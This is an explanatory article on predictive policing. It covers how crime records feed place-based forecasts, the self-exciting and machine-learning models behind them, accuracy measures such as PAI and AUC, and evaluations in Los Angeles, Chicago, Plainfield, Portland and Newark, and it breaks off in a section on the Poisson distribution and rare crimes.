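# Predictive policing from crime statistics: accuracy, rare crimes and fairness

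## How are crime forecasts made from police records?

Predictive policing uses statistics on past crime to forecast where offences are likely to happen, or who is likely to commit or suffer them, so that police can act beforehand. Most systems forecast places, which criminologists call place-based prediction. They divide a city into small squares, or cells, score each cell by the crime expected there over the next few hours or days, and send patrols to the cells with the highest scores. Person-based prediction scores individuals instead. Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which began in 2012, scored residents from 0 to 500 on their risk of shooting someone or being shot, according to the R Street Institute, an American think tank.

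Both kinds learn from police files, so it helps to know how a crime gets into one.

### From a burglary to a number in a cell

Suppose someone forces the back door of a house on a Tuesday while the owners are at work. They come home at six, find a laptop missing and call the police. An officer visits, writes a report and enters it in the department's records management system, the database that holds its case files. The entry gives the type of crime, address, date and time.

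The time of the burglary is a guess because nobody saw the burglar. The report gives only a window, in this case 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. In *Self-Exciting Point Process Modeling of Crime*, the 2011 paper behind the best-known forecasting method, Mohler, Short and colleagues used the midpoint of each window as the time of the burglary, which for this house would be 1 p.m.

Software then converts the address into map coordinates, a step called geocoding. When researchers in Seattle tried to match about two million police records to the city's streets, they excluded 19% because they gave an intersection, which belongs to several streets, and another 2% because they gave only a name, such as that of a university. If the address is usable, its coordinates fall inside one cell, and the software adds one to that cell's burglary count. In the system that police in Los Angeles and in Kent, England, tested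 between 2011 and 2013, each cell was 150 metres (about 500 feet) on a side, and a program on the police server sent out new reports once an hour (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015, *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*).

A burglary enters police records as a reported incident when its victims call the police. Other offences are recorded because an officer saw them, and Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, call these discovered incidents. Drug possession is a typical case. It has no victim to call the police, so the record depends heavily on where officers happen to be. Forecasts made from these records can predict only reported or discovered incidents, so they leave out burglaries that nobody reports. Ensign and colleagues point out that PredPol, the commercial system that grew out of the work of Mohler's group,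 predicts where incidents will be reported or discovered, "not where *crime* will happen".

A forecast built on arrests will differ from one built on emergency calls, as the law professor Andrew Ferguson told a workshop whose proceedings appear in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025). The Los Angeles trial covered only burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which victims usually have to report themselves. These offenses made up 55% of the crime reported there.

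### Why past crime helps to forecast future crime

These methods are useful only because crime is not spread evenly or randomly across a city. Weisburd, Bushway and colleagues (2004), in *Trajectories of Crime at Places*, linked 1,544,604 incident reports from 14 years in Seattle to 29,849 street segments, each covering both sides of a street between two intersections. Roughly half of the recorded crime each year fell on 4 to 5% of the segments. The figure people usually quote comes from a city audit, which found about 50% of street crime on 4.5% of blocks (Barnett, 2011, *City Audit Finds Half of All Crime Happens on 4.5 Percent*).

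If the reports were spread evenly, each street segment would average between three and four a year. Because half of them come from 4.5% of the segments, those segments average about 40 a year and the rest about two. Small areas with far more recorded crime than most are called hot spots.

For forecasting, it matters even more that hot spots stay in the same places, because police can then predict much of where next year's crime will be from where last year's was. A later study of Seattle, covering 1989 to 2004, found half of the crime on 5 to 6% of blocks and more than a fifth on just 1%. Most blocks kept much the same crime rate throughout, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Block by Block* (2011). Some blocks in supposedly bad neighbourhoods had little or no crime. Crime appears similarly concentrated in other large cities, so criminologists speak of a "law of crime concentration".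 The Manhattan Institute summarises it as about half of crime on 5% of street segments and a quarter on 1%.

A faster pattern adds to this slow one. After a burglary, the same house is at higher risk of another for some time, which is called repeat victimisation. The houses around it are also at higher risk for some weeks. This is the near-repeat effect, which *Near repeat analysis*, an online guide, traces to work that Townsley, Homel and Chaseling published in 2003. The effect is not limited to burglary. Jerry Ratcliffe told the National Academies workshop that he and a colleague found that in the two weeks after a shooting in Philadelphia, another within 400 feet was 33% more likely than expected.

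Criminologists have two explanations for repeat burglaries. One is that the first burglary raises the risk of another, because the burglar now knows the back doors and alleys and comes back. The other is that the house was an easy target all along. The risk should fade within weeks if the first explanation is right, but persist until somebody makes the house more secure if the second is. Much of the difference between forecasting methods is in how much recorded crime they attribute to each explanation.

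### Counting and smoothing

The simplest method is to lay a grid over the city, count the crimes in each cell over a past period and rank the cells. The main decision is how far back to count. The Los Angeles police used maps of the past seven days, which show new clusters but also a lot of noise. For an experiment with foot patrols in Philadelphia, researchers ranked areas on three years of crime, giving the most recent year a weight of 1, the year before it 0.5 and the oldest 0.25.

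Counting crimes in grid cells can hide clusters because the grid lines are arbitrary. Three burglaries around one corner may fall in three different cells, so that no cell stands out. Kernel density estimation deals with this by smoothing. The software gives each past crime a value that is highest at the spot where it happened and falls to zero with distance, then adds up the values at each point on the map. Hot spots are the places where the total peaks because crimes lie close together.

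Forecasters have to choose how wide to make the mounds, and the width affects how accurate the predictions are. For burglaries in Los Angeles's San Fernando Valley, a standard statistical procedure gave a width of about 300 metres for smoothing the long-run pattern. Mohler and colleagues got better predictions in 2011 with 130 metres, probably because a shopping street with no homes to burgle can be a hundred metres from a residential one.

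A variant from 2004, the prospective hot-spot map of Bowers, Johnson and Pease, accounts for near repeats by giving less weight to older and more distant crimes. Each past burglary adds 1/((1 + t)(1 + d)) to a cell's score, where t is its age in weeks and d is its distance in half-cell widths. A burglary that has just happened in the same spot adds 1, while one from a week ago, two half-widths away, adds 1/(2 × 3), or a sixth. Burglaries more than two months old or more than 400 metres away add nothing. The method's weakness is that this cutoff discards long-term patterns, such as a street having been a hot spot all last year.

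Chainey, Tompson and Uhlig (2008), in *Utility of Hotspot Mapping for Predicting Spatial Patterns of Crime*, compared four kinds of hot-spot map, including grid counts and kernel density maps, and researchers have made similar comparisons since. One later study, *Exploring Violent and Property Crime Geographically*, concluded that plain counts may work well enough without the more elaborate kernel density estimation.

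### Mapping what surrounds the crime

Risk terrain modelling forecasts crime from a place's surroundings. An analyst gathers maps of features that might attract or shelter crime, such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings, and checks whether past crimes tend to happen near each one. Each feature that passes the check becomes a weighted layer, and combining the layers gives every cell on the map a score. Cells where several risky features coincide score high.

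Unlike a hot-spot map, this method can flag a corner where nobody has yet recorded a crime, and it can also point to a reason for the risk. If petrol stations that stay open late are repeatedly linked to crime, because people gather there and get into fights, a city can change the lighting or the opening hours as well as send a patrol car. The R Street Institute prefers the method to commercial products largely because outsiders can inspect it. It still depends on police records, since it uses recorded crimes to determine which features get a weight.

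### The self-exciting model

PredPol's method came from the study of earthquakes. Seismologists divide earthquakes into background shocks, which arise on their own, and aftershocks, which earlier shocks trigger. Mohler and colleagues noticed that burglaries in Los Angeles cluster in time in much the same way, and applied the same mathematics to them. Statisticians call such a model self-exciting because each event temporarily raises the expected rate of further events nearby.

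In the version that the Los Angeles police tried out, the expected rate of crime in cell n at time t is

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

- λₙ(t) is the expected rate, for example in burglaries per day.
- μₙ is the background rate of the cell, which stays constant and stands for everything lasting about the place.
- tᵢ is the time of an earlier crime i in the same cell, and Σ means adding up one term for every such crime.
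- θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime directly sets off.
- ω is the speed at which the effect fades. Its inverse, 1/ω, is the average delay before a follow-up crime.
- e is the constant 2.718…, which makes the fading exponential: fast at first, then slower.

For example, suppose θ = 0.2 and the delay is ten days, so ω = 0.1. Mohler's group used these values in 2011 to simulate data on a scale like that of real crime. Cell A is a quiet block with a background rate of 0.01 burglaries a day. It had burglaries ten days ago and two days ago. The older one now adds 0.2 × 0.1 × e^(−1), or 0.007, and the newer one adds 0.2 × 0.1 × e^(−0.2), or 0.016. The total is about 0.034, more than three times the background rate. Cell B is a busier block with a background rate of 0.03 and no recent burglaries, so its total is 0.03.

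Today A ranks above B, so the patrol goes to A. If ten more days pass without a burglary in either cell, A falls to 0.019 while B stays the same, and B then ranks higher. Even at its peak, A has only about a 3% chance of a burglary in the next 24 hours, so a cell can top the model's ranking and still have no burglaries on most days.

The software has to estimate μ, θ and ω from police records, which don't show whether a burglary was a background event or an aftershock. It does this by alternating between two steps. Starting from a rough guess at the values, it first divides the credit for each recorded crime between the background rate and earlier crimes, in proportion to what each adds to the total. If a new burglary struck cell A today, about 30% of the credit would go to the background rate, a little under half to the burglary two days ago and 22% to the older one. The software then uses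 these credits to update the values. The share of all crimes credited to earlier crimes becomes the new θ, the average delay between the linked pairs gives the new ω, and the number of crimes credited to the background, divided by the number of days, gives the new μ. It repeats both steps until the values settle.

When Mohler's group ran a more flexible version of the model on 5,376 burglaries from 2004 and 2005, it attributed about 13% of them to earlier burglaries, and roughly 63% of those were at the same house. The model attributed most burglaries to the background, even though burglary is the textbook case of contagion.

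That split can be wrong. *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates* (Reinhart and Greenhouse, 2017) shows that the two patterns are generally confounded. A run of burglaries on one street could come from a returning burglar or from a street that is easy to burgle, and a model that leaves out features of the place can attribute the burglaries to the wrong cause. The paper adds such features to a self-exciting model, in effect combining it with risk terrain modelling. The formula above has no such features. It also raises the rate only in the cell where a burglary happened, though the house next door may be in a different cell. The 2011 version let the effect spread over distance.

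### Machine learning on many features

The remaining approach makes fewer assumptions about how crime works. The developer builds a table with one row for every cell in every past time window, such as an eight-hour shift. The columns hold possible predictors, such as recent crimes in and around the cell, the day of the week, the season, holidays and stadium matches. A final column shows whether police recorded a crime in that cell during that shift. A learning algorithm searches for combinations of predictors that tend to occur with a recorded crime. The developer then gives it a cell's predictors for tonight, and it estimates the probability that a crime will be recorded there.

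Such a system can find patterns that nobody thought to write into a formula, and it can forecast different crimes for different hours. It is less clear whether the extra data are worth including. Ratcliffe told the National Academies workshop about a Swedish study by Doyle and Gerell (2024), in which adding features of places and residents improved the predictions, but past crime alone still did "a really good job".

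### What officers receive

In the Los Angeles trial, the software re-estimated its values at four each morning from the past 365 days of records, ranked the cells and kept the top 20 for each division and shift. A commander printed a simple map showing these cells as boxes, with a list of the nearest cross streets, and officers got it at roll call. In the Foothill division, the boxes covered 0.38% of the area. Officers had orders to "get in the box" whenever they were free between calls, but they could decide what to do there. A typical visit lasted about 20 minutes.

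On some days the boxes came from a human crime analyst, who took an hour and a half to two hours to choose them, and the officers could not tell the difference. In the Southwest division, only 27% of the analyst's boxes were in the same place the next day, because the analyst chased the latest crimes. Mohler and colleagues found that 97% of the algorithm's boxes were in the same place the next day and 62% were still there after a month. The algorithm's makers presented it as a way to follow fast-moving crime, but its boxes moved little, which suggests that the background rate, which is close to a count of last year's crimes, largely determined where the boxes went.

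### From pin maps to software suites

Police marked crimes with pins on wall maps long before they had computers. The modern interest in hot spots dates from 1989, when Lawrence Sherman and colleagues found that 3% of addresses in Minneapolis produced half of all calls to the police. Computer mapping spread through larger departments over the next two decades. The idea of using algorithms to predict crime took hold around 2009, when the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Department of Justice, paid seven agencies to develop predictive models. William Bratton, then chief of police in Los Angeles, was among those who promoted the idea.

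PredPol grew out of a collaboration between his department and the University of California, Los Angeles, around 2010, and became a company in January 2012. Its founders, the anthropologist Jeffrey Brantingham and the mathematician George Mohler, co-wrote both the 2011 paper and the 2015 report on the field trials. Three of their co-authors on the 2015 report sat on the company's advisory board. PredPol became the most widely used product of its kind in the United States, and in 2019 the company said that 60 police departments used it.

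By then the company was losing customers. Several cities cancelled over the cost, and Los Angeles dropped the software in 2020. That year Santa Cruz, the company's home town, became the first American city to ban predictive policing. The company renamed itself Geolitica. In August 2023 the head of SoundThinking, a gunshot-detector firm formerly called ShotSpotter, told investors that the firm was taking over Geolitica's engineers, patents and customers. Geolitica closed at the end of that year.

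By 2026 few forces buy a stand-alone forecasting product, and few vendors use the term "predictive policing", but the methods survive in broader products. SoundThinking includes forecasts in a wider set of police software. The R Street Institute reports that vendors now advertise "data fusion" and "real-time intelligence", with forecasts running alongside cameras and face recognition in a single control room. Risk terrain modelling continues as an open method. New York's police use Patternizr, which links burglaries and robberies that may share a culprit but does not make forecasts. Person-based scoring has declined further. Chicago shut down its list in 2019, and since February 2025 the European Union has banned systems that predict a person's offending from profiling alone.

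Plain hot-spot maps are still widely used, and the distinction between them and predictions is unclear. Colombia's national police has a platform, IAPOL, that turns old records into weekly heat maps for planning patrols. The police describe it in their documents as a predictive model, but outside researchers have objected that part of it only summarises where crime has occurred.

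## How accurate are the forecasts, and how should accuracy be measured?

Researchers usually test a forecasting method on past data. They give it the records up to a certain date, have it predict the following days or months, and compare the predictions with the crimes police recorded in that period. In a stricter version, forecasters submit their predictions before the period starts, so nobody can adjust a method to fit the results. Both tests measure accuracy against recorded crime, so a correct forecast of a burglary that nobody reports counts as a false alarm.

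Comparing a forecast with what happened puts each cell into one of four groups. A flagged cell is a true positive if a crime occurs there and a false positive if none does. An unflagged cell is a false negative, or miss, if a crime occurs there and a true negative if none does. Nearly all measures of accuracy are ratios of these four counts, but the same forecast can score very well on one measure and very badly on another.

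### One day in a city of 10,000 cells

If a city is divided into 10,000 cells and 20 of them have a robbery on a given day, the base rate is 0.2%. A program that predicts "no robbery" for every cell is correct for 9,980 of them, so its accuracy is 99.8%, but it is useless for directing patrols because it never identifies a cell where a robbery will happen.

A model that catches half of the robberies and wrongly flags 5% of the cells without one flags 10 cells correctly and 499 wrongly. It also misses 10 robberies, so it is right about 9,491 of the 10,000 cells, or 94.9%. Judged by accuracy alone, it is worse than the program that always predicts "no", which is right about 99.8% of them.

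| Measure | Definition | Always "no" | The model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all cells predicted correctly | 99.8% | 94.9% |
| Recall, or hit rate | Share of cells with a robbery that the model flagged | 0% | 10 ÷ 20 = 50% |
| False positive rate | Share of cells without a robbery that the model flagged | 0% | 499 ÷ 9,980 = 5% |
| Precision | Share of flagged cells that had a robbery | No flags | 10 ÷ 509 = 2% |
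| Predictive Accuracy Index (PAI) | Share of crime caught ÷ share of area flagged | No flags | 50% ÷ 5.09% = 9.8 |
| Prediction Efficiency Index (PEI) | PAI ÷ highest PAI possible for the same area | No flags | 9.8 ÷ 19.6 = 0.5 |

The model's flags have a precision of only 2%, but they are right about ten times as often as random ones. Officers who visited all 509 flagged cells would find no robbery that day in 98% of them, compared with 99.8% if they had picked cells at random. The PAI of 9.8 expresses this improvement. As long as no cell has more than one robbery, the PAI is the precision divided by the base rate.

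With rare crimes, a forecast is usually wrong about nearly every cell it flags, even when it is far better than chance. If robberies were a hundred times as common, with 2,000 cells affected, a model with the same recall and false positive rate would have a precision of 71%, but its predictive accuracy index (PAI) would drop to 3.6. Precision and PAI are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common the crime is.

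The PEI compares the model with a perfect map of the same size. A perfect map of 509 cells would catch all 20 robberies, for a PAI of 19.6. The model's PAI is half that, so its PEI is 0.5. The PAI and PEI can move in opposite directions. Suppose the police can visit only ten cells, and two of the model's top ten have a robbery. The model then catches 10% of the robberies in 0.1% of the area, so its PAI rises to 100. But a perfect choice of ten cells would have caught ten robberies, so the PEI falls to 0.2.

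### What "90% accurate" meant in Chicago

In 2022 the University of Chicago announced that a model developed there could predict crimes a week ahead "with about 90% accuracy". The figure was real, but it was an AUC, not the precision or the accuracy in the table above.

A crime model gives each cell a score, and someone has to choose the cutoff above which a cell is flagged. A lower cutoff catches more crimes but produces more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate for every possible cutoff. The area under this curve (AUC) is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones.

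The AUC is also the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with a crime than to a randomly chosen case without one.

AUC is a fair test of how well a model ranks cases, and it doesn't depend on the cutoff. But it compares one robbery cell with one empty cell at a time, while the example city has 499 empty cells for every cell with a robbery. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the model in the table has an AUC of about 0.88. This means it scores the robbery cell higher in 88% of pairs, which sounds close to the Chicago figure. In the other 12%, the empty cell scores higher, so on average about 1,200 empty cells outscore each robbery cell, and a model with an AUC near 0.9 can have a precision of 2%.

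The Chicago model did better than that on precision, partly because its task was easier. A team led by Ishanu Chattopadhyay divided the city into tiles about 1,000 feet across and predicted, separately for violent and property crime, whether each tile would have at least one offence on a given day. The team calculated an AUC for each tile and averaged them. So the "90%" means that, in the same tile, the model scores a day with a crime higher than a day without one about nine times out of ten. The precision was 46% for violent crime and 43% for property crime, so more than half of the alarms were false.

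Two choices helped the forecasts score well. The team counted a prediction as correct if the crime came within a day of the predicted date. To keep the computation manageable, it also dropped every tile where police recorded crimes on fewer than 5% of days, which left 2,205 tiles, roughly a third of the city. The results therefore describe the parts of Chicago with more recorded crime, where a crime within any three-day window is not very unusual. The "violent crime" category combined homicide with assault and battery, which are far more common.

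The team also used the model to study the police. When they raised crime by 10% in a simulation, predicted arrests rose by about 15% in well-off neighbourhoods and fell by more than 30% in the rest of the city. Real records showed a similar pattern. Between winter and summer, crime went up by about the same percentage in rich and poor areas, but arrests per crime rose in the rich areas and fell elsewhere. The researchers concluded that when police are stretched, officers move from poorer neighbourhoods to wealthier ones. This is plausible, but they inferred the movement from arrests alone, because they had no data on where officers were.

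### Four cities, twelve hours ahead

In *Deep Learning for Crime Forecasting*, Albors Zumel, Tizzoni and Campedelli (2025) tried to predict where crimes would happen in the next 12 hours in Baltimore, Chicago, Los Angeles and Philadelphia, and they reported precision prominently. They used small cells of 0.2 square kilometres, about 450 metres on a side, and five offences that are relatively likely to be reported: burglary, car theft, assault, robbery and homicide.

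Their model was a convolutional LSTM, a type of neural network originally designed to predict rain from radar images. It takes a series of maps and predicts the next one. Each map had 39 layers. One showed past crime, 12 used mobile phone data to show how many people visited different kinds of places, and 26 came from the census.

In all four cities, the model found more than 65% of the cells that had a crime (its recall), but fewer than 10% of the cells it flagged had one (its precision). The researchers focused on recall because a miss means that no help goes to a place that needs it. Raising the cutoff reduced recall sharply and barely improved precision.

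In Chicago, about 74 of these crimes were recorded in an average half-day, and the city's area equals about 2,950 cells of this size. If every crime were in a different cell, the model would catch about 48 of them. At 8% precision, the highest it reached there, it would have to flag about 600 cells to do so. That is a fifth of the city, more than any police force could patrol as a special priority. But random flags would be right only 2.5% of the time, so the model is about three times as precise as random flagging.

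The true figure for a whole city is probably somewhat worse. Albors Zumel and colleagues trained and tested the model on sections of about 50 square kilometres, and kept only those with at least two crimes to make the data less lopsided. A police department could not do this, because it would not know in advance which sections would have fewer than two crimes.

The study also reports a more lenient measure, which counts a flag as correct if the crime was in a neighbouring cell. Precision then rises to about 50%. According to the study, an officer could walk to the next cell in five to eight minutes. The measure is therefore reasonable for a patrol, but each forecast now covers a cell and its eight neighbours, an area of 1.8 square kilometres. If Chicago's crimes were spread evenly, a randomly chosen cell would pass this test about 20% of the time. The model still beats chance by a factor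 of two or three, but most of the rise from under 10% to 50% comes from making the target area nine times as large.

The authors advise against using their results to direct police, because so many false alarms could lead to unjustified policing of the areas flagged.

### Plainfield and the dartboard

Tests on old data don't show how well a commercial product works in daily use. In 2023 The Markup, an American news outlet that investigates technology, checked predictions that Geolitica, formerly PredPol, had made for the small city of Plainfield, New Jersey. A patrol may scare off a burglar, which makes a correct prediction look wrong. Plainfield suited the test unusually well because its police had bought the software but hardly used it. Officers had visited the predicted place in only 129 cases, apparently by coincidence, and the reporters could exclude these.

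Between 25 February and 18 December 2018 the software made 23,760 predictions, or 80 a day. Each was for a type of crime in a box of about 500 by 500 feet during a shift of just under 12 hours. The reporters counted a prediction as correct if police recorded that type of crime in that box during that shift. They enlarged the boxes to 600 by 600 feet to allow for imprecise addresses.

Of 5,722 predictions of a robbery or aggravated assault, 32 (0.6%) were correct. They matched 20 of the 139 such crimes in the police reports, a recall of 14%. Predictions sometimes overlapped, so one crime could match more than one prediction. For burglary, 10,141 predictions matched only 8 of 116 offences. When the reporters counted any type of crime as a match, 18% of predictions had one.

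The Markup concluded that the software did "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map". It gave no figure for the darts, but we can estimate one:

- Plainfield covers about 6 square miles, or 167 million square feet. A 600-foot box is 360,000 square feet, which is 0.215% of the city.
- The 139 robberies and assaults happened over 297 days. That is 0.47 a day, or 0.23 in a 12-hour shift.
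- A random box in a random shift therefore has a 0.23 × 0.00215 chance of a match, which is 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

If crimes were equally likely at all hours and in all parts of the city, 5,722 darts thrown at random would have scored about 3 hits for robbery and assault. Geolitica scored 32, or 11 times as many. For burglary, the darts would have scored about 4 hits and the software scored 8, a difference small enough that it could be luck. The comparison with darts is therefore about right for burglary but greatly understates the software's accuracy for robbery and assault.

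A better-informed random baseline would avoid parks and railway lines. Adepeju, Rosser and Cheng (2016), in *Novel evaluation metrics for sparse spatio-temporal point process hotspot predictions*, built one for the London borough of Camden and the south side of Chicago. It picked cells at random, but only from those that had ever had a crime of the type being predicted. For assault, burglary and car theft, it did 1.2 to 1.5 times as well as pure chance. For shoplifting, which can only happen where there are shops, it did four times as well. Geolitica's robbery predictions would probably have beaten this baseline too.

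It is less clear that the forecasts would have beaten a list of last year's worst blocks. In Seattle, patrolling the 4.5% of blocks that have about half of the crime would give a PAI of roughly 11 without any software. This figure counts blocks instead of area and combines all crimes, so the comparison isn't strict, but it shows that doing 11 times as well as chance is not much of an achievement in a city where crime is concentrated.

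The low precision also matters to the officers who have to act on the forecasts. The few visits they made in Plainfield lasted about 20 minutes on average. Spending 20 minutes in each of the 5,722 boxes would have taken about 1,900 hours. Since 20 minutes is one thirty-sixth of a 12-hour shift, officers could have expected to be present for about one robbery or assault in ten months. Any benefit would have to come almost entirely from deterring offenders, which this kind of test can't measure.

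### The Portland forecasting contest

The best-known attempt to compare methods on equal terms was the National Institute of Justice's 2017 contest, which offered $1.2 million in prizes. Contestants received five years of calls-for-service records from the police in Portland, Oregon. By 28 February they had to submit maps forecasting where calls would be most concentrated over periods of one week to three months starting on 1 March. The contest had separate categories for burglary, car theft, street crime and all calls together.

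The organisers tested 62 algorithms and scored the entries on PAI and PEI*, the version of the PEI in the table above. Hunt (2018), a scientist at the institute, wrote in *NIJ's Real-Time Crime Forecasting Challenge* that no single algorithm did well in every category and period. Burglary was harder to forecast than street crime or car theft. Hunt attributed this to fewer repeat and near-repeat burglaries, which meant that forecasters needed a longer period to get good results.

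The rules allowed contestants to flag between 0.25 and 0.75 square miles of a city of about 148. As the example with ten cells showed, flagging less area usually raises the PAI, because the top of the ranking has the most crime per cell. One of the most successful teams was Michael Porter and PredPol's George Mohler. They flagged the smallest area allowed, which was 0.17% of Portland. Their results, in Mohler and Porter (2017), *Rotational grid, PAI-maximizing crime forecasts*, show what a high PAI looks like in actual crimes:

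| Forecast | Crimes in flagged area | Crimes in city | Recall | PAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary, one week | 1 | 20 | 5% | 29.5 |
| Burglary, three months | 8 | 268 | 3% | 17.6 |
| Car theft, three months | 55 | 805 | 7% | 40.3 |
| Street crime, three months | 1,253 | 8,480 | 15% | 87.0 |

The street crime result is impressive. The forecasters identified in advance a quarter of a square mile that produced 15% of the city's calls about assaults, robberies, threats, drugs and similar trouble. The PAI of 29.5 in the first row looks almost as good as the result for car theft, but it rests on a single burglary. If that burglary had happened outside the flagged area, the PAI would have been zero. With so few crimes, the ranking of methods depends partly on luck.

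The grid also affected the scores. Contestants could choose the shape and angle of their cells, and Mohler and Porter wrote a program that rotated and shifted the grid until it gave the best PAI on earlier data. This raised the PAI of their random forest, a machine learning method, from 13.6 to 18.1 for burglary and from 79 to 85 for street crime. The improvement is legitimate if officers can patrol the tilted rectangles, but it comes from redrawing the boundaries rather than from understanding crime better.

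Hunt found the same sensitivity across the contest, where entries with smaller cells tended to have a higher PAI but not a higher PEI*. A department that switched to smaller cells could therefore see its PAI rise and mistakenly credit its patrol strategy. Hunt recommended keeping the cell size constant when judging a strategy, and suggested that the PAI might need a correction for cell size. *A Discussion of Current Crime Forecasting Indices* (*Security Journal*, 2023) argues for using PEI* together with other measures, because PEI* judges a forecast against what was achievable with the same area.

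The Chicago team later ran its model on the Portland data and beat the best contest entries in 119 of 120 comparisons. That is a strong result, but the outcomes had been public for years by then, and the contest had required forecasts made before the outcomes were known.

### Do complex models beat a simple count?

Police already have some idea of where crime happens, so beating chance is a low bar. Elgin, Illinois, had used Geolitica's software and dropped it. In a 2019 thesis quoted in The Markup's Plainfield analysis, Elgin's police chief, Ana Lalley, wrote that many officers believed they could make similar predictions from experience. The comparison that matters to a department is with a method it could run on a spreadsheet, such as counting past crimes.

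In the 2016 study of Camden and south Chicago, Adepeju and colleagues compared PredPol's self-exciting model with a kernel density map of crimes from the previous 60 days. They made daily forecasts for 100 days and flagged 20% of the area, which is far more than police could patrol intensively. In Chicago, the self-exciting model predicted only slightly better than the kernel map. The areas it flagged contained 51.5% of burglaries, against 48.8% for the kernel map, and 39.8% of car thefts, against 39.1%. The gains were larger in Camden, where its flagged areas contained 60% of assaults, against 52%, and 47% of burglaries, against 39%.

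For shoplifting in Camden, the cells selected by the kernel map contained 74% of thefts, while cells chosen at random from those with any past shoplifting contained 82%. The kernel map probably did worse because smoothing spreads the risk into nearby streets without shops. The cells selected by the self-exciting model contained 92%. The simple method used as a baseline therefore has to suit the crime, because beating a badly chosen baseline is weak evidence that a new model is good.

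Wheeler and Steenbeek (2020), in *Mapping the Risk Terrain for Crime Using Machine Learning*, made a similar point with robberies in Dallas. They divided the city into cells of 200 by 200 feet and made long-term forecasts with a random forest, which averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees built on different samples of the data. They gave it data on nearby businesses and residents. The forest greatly outperformed both kernel density estimation and risk terrain modelling, but only slightly outperformed a count of earlier robberies in each cell.

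One reason may be that the count already includes most of what the other data could add. If a bar and a badly lit car park attract robbers to a corner, that corner will already have had robberies, and the bar and car park will probably still be there next year. In support of this, Wheeler and Steenbeek report in the notes to their Dallas study that a random forest trained only on the map coordinates of each cell still predicted future robberies very well.

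It is still unclear whether newer, more powerful methods forecast crime better than a simple ranking of cells by past crime, partly because researchers often leave that baseline out of their comparisons. In the 2025 study of four cities, a neural network beat logistic regression, a random forest and a simpler neural network. But the researchers did not compare it with a ranking by past crime, and they deliberately left out self-exciting models. Adding phone data on people's movements to a version of the network that already used two weeks of past data and census figures improved a combined score of precision and recall by only about 2%.

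*From Data to Action*, a February 2026 benchmark by Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana, compares simple and complex methods for predicting which 1,000-foot cells in Newark, New Jersey, would have a crime in a given month, using data from 2020 to 2023. The simplest method was the average number of crimes in the cell over the past six months. The next simplest added a kernel density estimate and a term for the usual level of crime in each census tract. The complex methods, which also used data on residents, businesses and the weather, included XGBoost and the related Explainable Boosting Machine. XGBoost builds hundreds of decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. The table gives the AUC of each method.

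| Crime | Cell-months with a crime | Six-month average | With kernel density | XGBoost | Explainable Boosting Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 4.0% | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Burglary | 4.8% | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Theft | 8.1% | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Aggravated assault and homicide | 9.1% | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Car theft | 23.0% | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

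The six-month average does much worse than every other method for most crimes. This only appears to contradict the Dallas result, because the average does nearly as well as the best model on car theft, the one crime common enough for six months to reveal a pattern. For robbery, most cells had no cases in the past six months, so those cells all got the same score and the method could not rank them. Looking further back or using data from neighbouring cells would help. The second method in the table does the latter, and it gets within 0.02 to 0.06 of the best model using only past crime.

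The remaining gap could matter in practice. If a city could give special attention to 10% of the cells each month, the best model would flag 39% of the cell-months with an assault or homicide, with a precision of 36%. The kernel density method would flag 32%, with a precision of 29%. Of the 716 cell-months with such a crime in the test data, the best model would correctly flag about 50 more. Whether these extra flags are worth the cost of the software and additional data depends on what the city does with them.

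The improvement seems to come more from the extra data than from a more complicated algorithm. Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana also tried a regression limited to ten terms, which anyone could check by hand. Its AUC for assault and homicide was 0.84, only 0.01 below that of XGBoost, which used hundreds of trees. However, several of the terms, such as the share of households headed by a woman, describe the residents, and a city may not want to direct police on that basis even if it makes the forecast slightly better.

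The Newark study also shows how much the choice of measure matters. With the cutoff that best balanced recall against false alarms, the models' accuracy for assault and homicide ranged from 65% to 73%, whereas a program that always predicted "no" would have scored 91%. The models' recall was 60% to 92%, and their precision was 15% to 23%. When the researchers raised the cutoff so that only the top 10% of cells were flagged, the best model's PAI rose from 2.6 to 3.9, although the model itself had not changed. They warn that a high PAI for the top few per cent of cells mostly reflects easy cases, places everyone already knows are dangerous, and recommend reporting several measures together.

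## Why are rare crimes hard to predict, and how much data would be enough?

Forecasts of rare crimes go wrong partly because of chance and partly because police don't know the exact risk in each cell of a city. Even if they did, chance would remain, just as someone who knows that a die is fair still can't predict the next roll. Police have to estimate the risks from past crimes, and more data can improve those estimates but can't remove chance.

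### When every risk is known

Statisticians usually describe rare events with the Poisson distribution. It gives the probability of each possible count when events happen independently of one another and at a steady average rate. If λ is the average number of events in a period, the probability of exactly k events is

P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, and 0! counts as 1. The probability of no events at all is therefore e^(−λ).

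Wheeler (2014), in *Understanding uncertainty crime counts and the Poisson distribution*, applies the Poisson formula to a place that averages two homicides a year. The chance of five or more in any one year is just over 5%, so such a year would come about once in 19 years even if the place became no more dangerous. Among 1,000 towns like this, about 50 would have five or more homicides in any given year, and many of their residents would believe they were living through a crime wave.

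The Poisson distribution often fits low counts of killings well, even though killings are not fully independent, since one gang shooting can provoke another. On one day in July 2008, four people were murdered in London in separate incidents. In *London Murders*, Spiegelhalter and Barnett (2009) asked whether this was a freak event and found that the city's murders follow a predictable pattern. In a city with 100 killings a year, the Poisson distribution gives a day with four or more about once in 15 years, even if the killings are unconnected.

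The same city's yearly total is fairly easy to forecast, because random variation alone usually leaves it between 80 and 120. The locations are much harder to forecast. Suppose police know the true risk of a killing in each of the 10,000 cells of the city in the robbery example, and the riskiest 100 cells hold 10% of the total risk. Together those cells average 10 killings a year, or 0.1 per cell, which is ten times the city average.

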